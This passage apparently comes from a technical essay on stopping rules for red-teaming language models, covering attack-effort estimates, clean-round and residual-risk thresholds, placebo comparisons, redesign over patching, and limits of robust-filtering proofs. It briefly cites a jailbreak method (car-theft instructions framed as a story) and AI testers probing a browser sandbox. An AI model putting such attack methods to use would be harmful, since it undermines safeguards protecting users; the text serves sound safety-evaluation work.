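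The patches may have changed how much effort it takes to find the phrase. An attacker who sends random requests would need about 700,000 for an even chance of finding it. One with a better method might need far fewer, as the sudden rise in Firefox discoveries showed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore limits Good–Turing estimates of security to attackers who have no more resources than the assessor and search no more efficiently. Once an attacker publishes the phrase, other people can use it with almost no effort.

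Developers can measure the effort of finding failures directly by recording how many queries, hours or dollars a red team uses per failure. Ozment and Schechter suggest that such figures may be more useful than the rate of reports, given the black market in undiscovered flaws. Schechter had earlier proposed an open market for new flaws, in which the price of a flaw would roughly reflect the work needed to find it.

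### Stopping rules

The simplest rule, stopping after the first round in which the testers find no failures, gives the model another chance to pass by luck in every round. Suppose the model fails on 1% of requests and the patches do nothing. A round of 100 random tests has a 37% chance of finding no failures, so a developer who runs up to five rounds has a 90% chance of getting such a round. A single final round of 300 tests, with the size fixed beforehand, would have only a 5% chance of finding no failures.

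Requiring several clean rounds helps most if the testers differ. Three rounds of 100 random tests by the same method are no better than one round of 300. But if each team has an even chance of thinking to ask for car-theft instructions in a story, three independent teams will all overlook that method only one time in eight. Teams that share an instruction sheet or an attacking model aren't independent. Even varied teams can all miss something. Years of searching by different people and programs had left hundreds of flaws in Firefox. Every clean round must also come after the last patch, or it won't have tested the model that people will use.

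Developers can instead stop when the estimated residual risk falls below a threshold. *Assurances in Software Testing* proposes that certifiers set different thresholds for different levels of acceptable risk. If the threshold is 0.1%, finding no failures in 3,000 random tests after the last patch rules out a higher rate with 95% confidence. But at a million requests a day, a 0.1% rate means 1,000 unsafe answers daily. The threshold therefore has to depend on how many people will use the model and how much harm a failure could do. For failures that could kill many people, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical.

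Developers could also stop when a patch has no more effect than a placebo, a similar change that shouldn't affect the failure. For safety training, the placebo could be the same amount of training on unrelated material. If the attack success rate falls from 5% to 3% after either kind of training, the safety examples probably contributed little. PEEL makes a similar comparison with irrelevant edits.

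The placebo rule keeps developers from crediting a patch with an improvement that would have happened anyway, and from making further changes that bring only side effects. It requires large tests, because reliably telling a 2% failure rate from a 3% one takes nearly 4,000 attempts on each version. Developers can use the rule to decide when to give up on a kind of patch, but not when to release a model. The automated loop in *ReSI*, for example, stopped while many outside attacks still worked.

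When patches stop helping, or when each one creates almost as many failures as it removes, a change of design may help more. Mozilla had received several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, objects from which other objects in the program inherit properties. Its developers made the prototypes unchangeable by default instead of fixing these attacks one by one. The developers later saw in their logs that the AI tester had tried this route many times without success. A redesign like this removes many failures at once, so it reduces *N* much faster than individual patches do.

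### The loop and the assumptions of robust filtering

Unlike these stopping rules, outlier-filtering algorithms come with a proof that the result is accurate when the algorithm stops. The patch-and-retest loop only partly meets the assumptions behind that proof.

Bad points must be a limited share of the data. This condition usually holds in everyday use, because most ordinary requests get safe responses, but it can fail under attack. In *ARES*, most of the first search's attempts exposed a vulnerability. When the condition holds, a filter deletes at least as many bad points as good ones on average, whereas a safety patch that causes over-refusal can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

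The data must also stay the same while the algorithm runs. Retraining violates this, because it can strengthen old failures and create new ones. But the proof uses the assumption mainly to show that the number of mistakes doesn't rise on average. A patch that removes one failure and creates *r* others meets this weaker condition as long as *r* is no more than 1. A developer who measured *r* could therefore recover part of the argument. Filters and product fixes are closer to deleting a data point, since they don't change the model's weights.

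To recognise suspicious data, the algorithm needs a description of how much good data normally vary. Nobody has an equivalent description of a language model's safe behaviour, so developers rely on judges and on collections of harmless requests. The judges' errors limit what the loop can detect.

The loop is furthest from meeting the last assumption, that the algorithm checks every direction in the data before it stops. A red team can try only some of the ways a model might fail, and testing a random sample of requests can only bound the average failure rate for requests of that kind. Developers can sometimes check a small part of the system completely, such as the rule that decides which files an agent may open, but they can't check everything a user might type.
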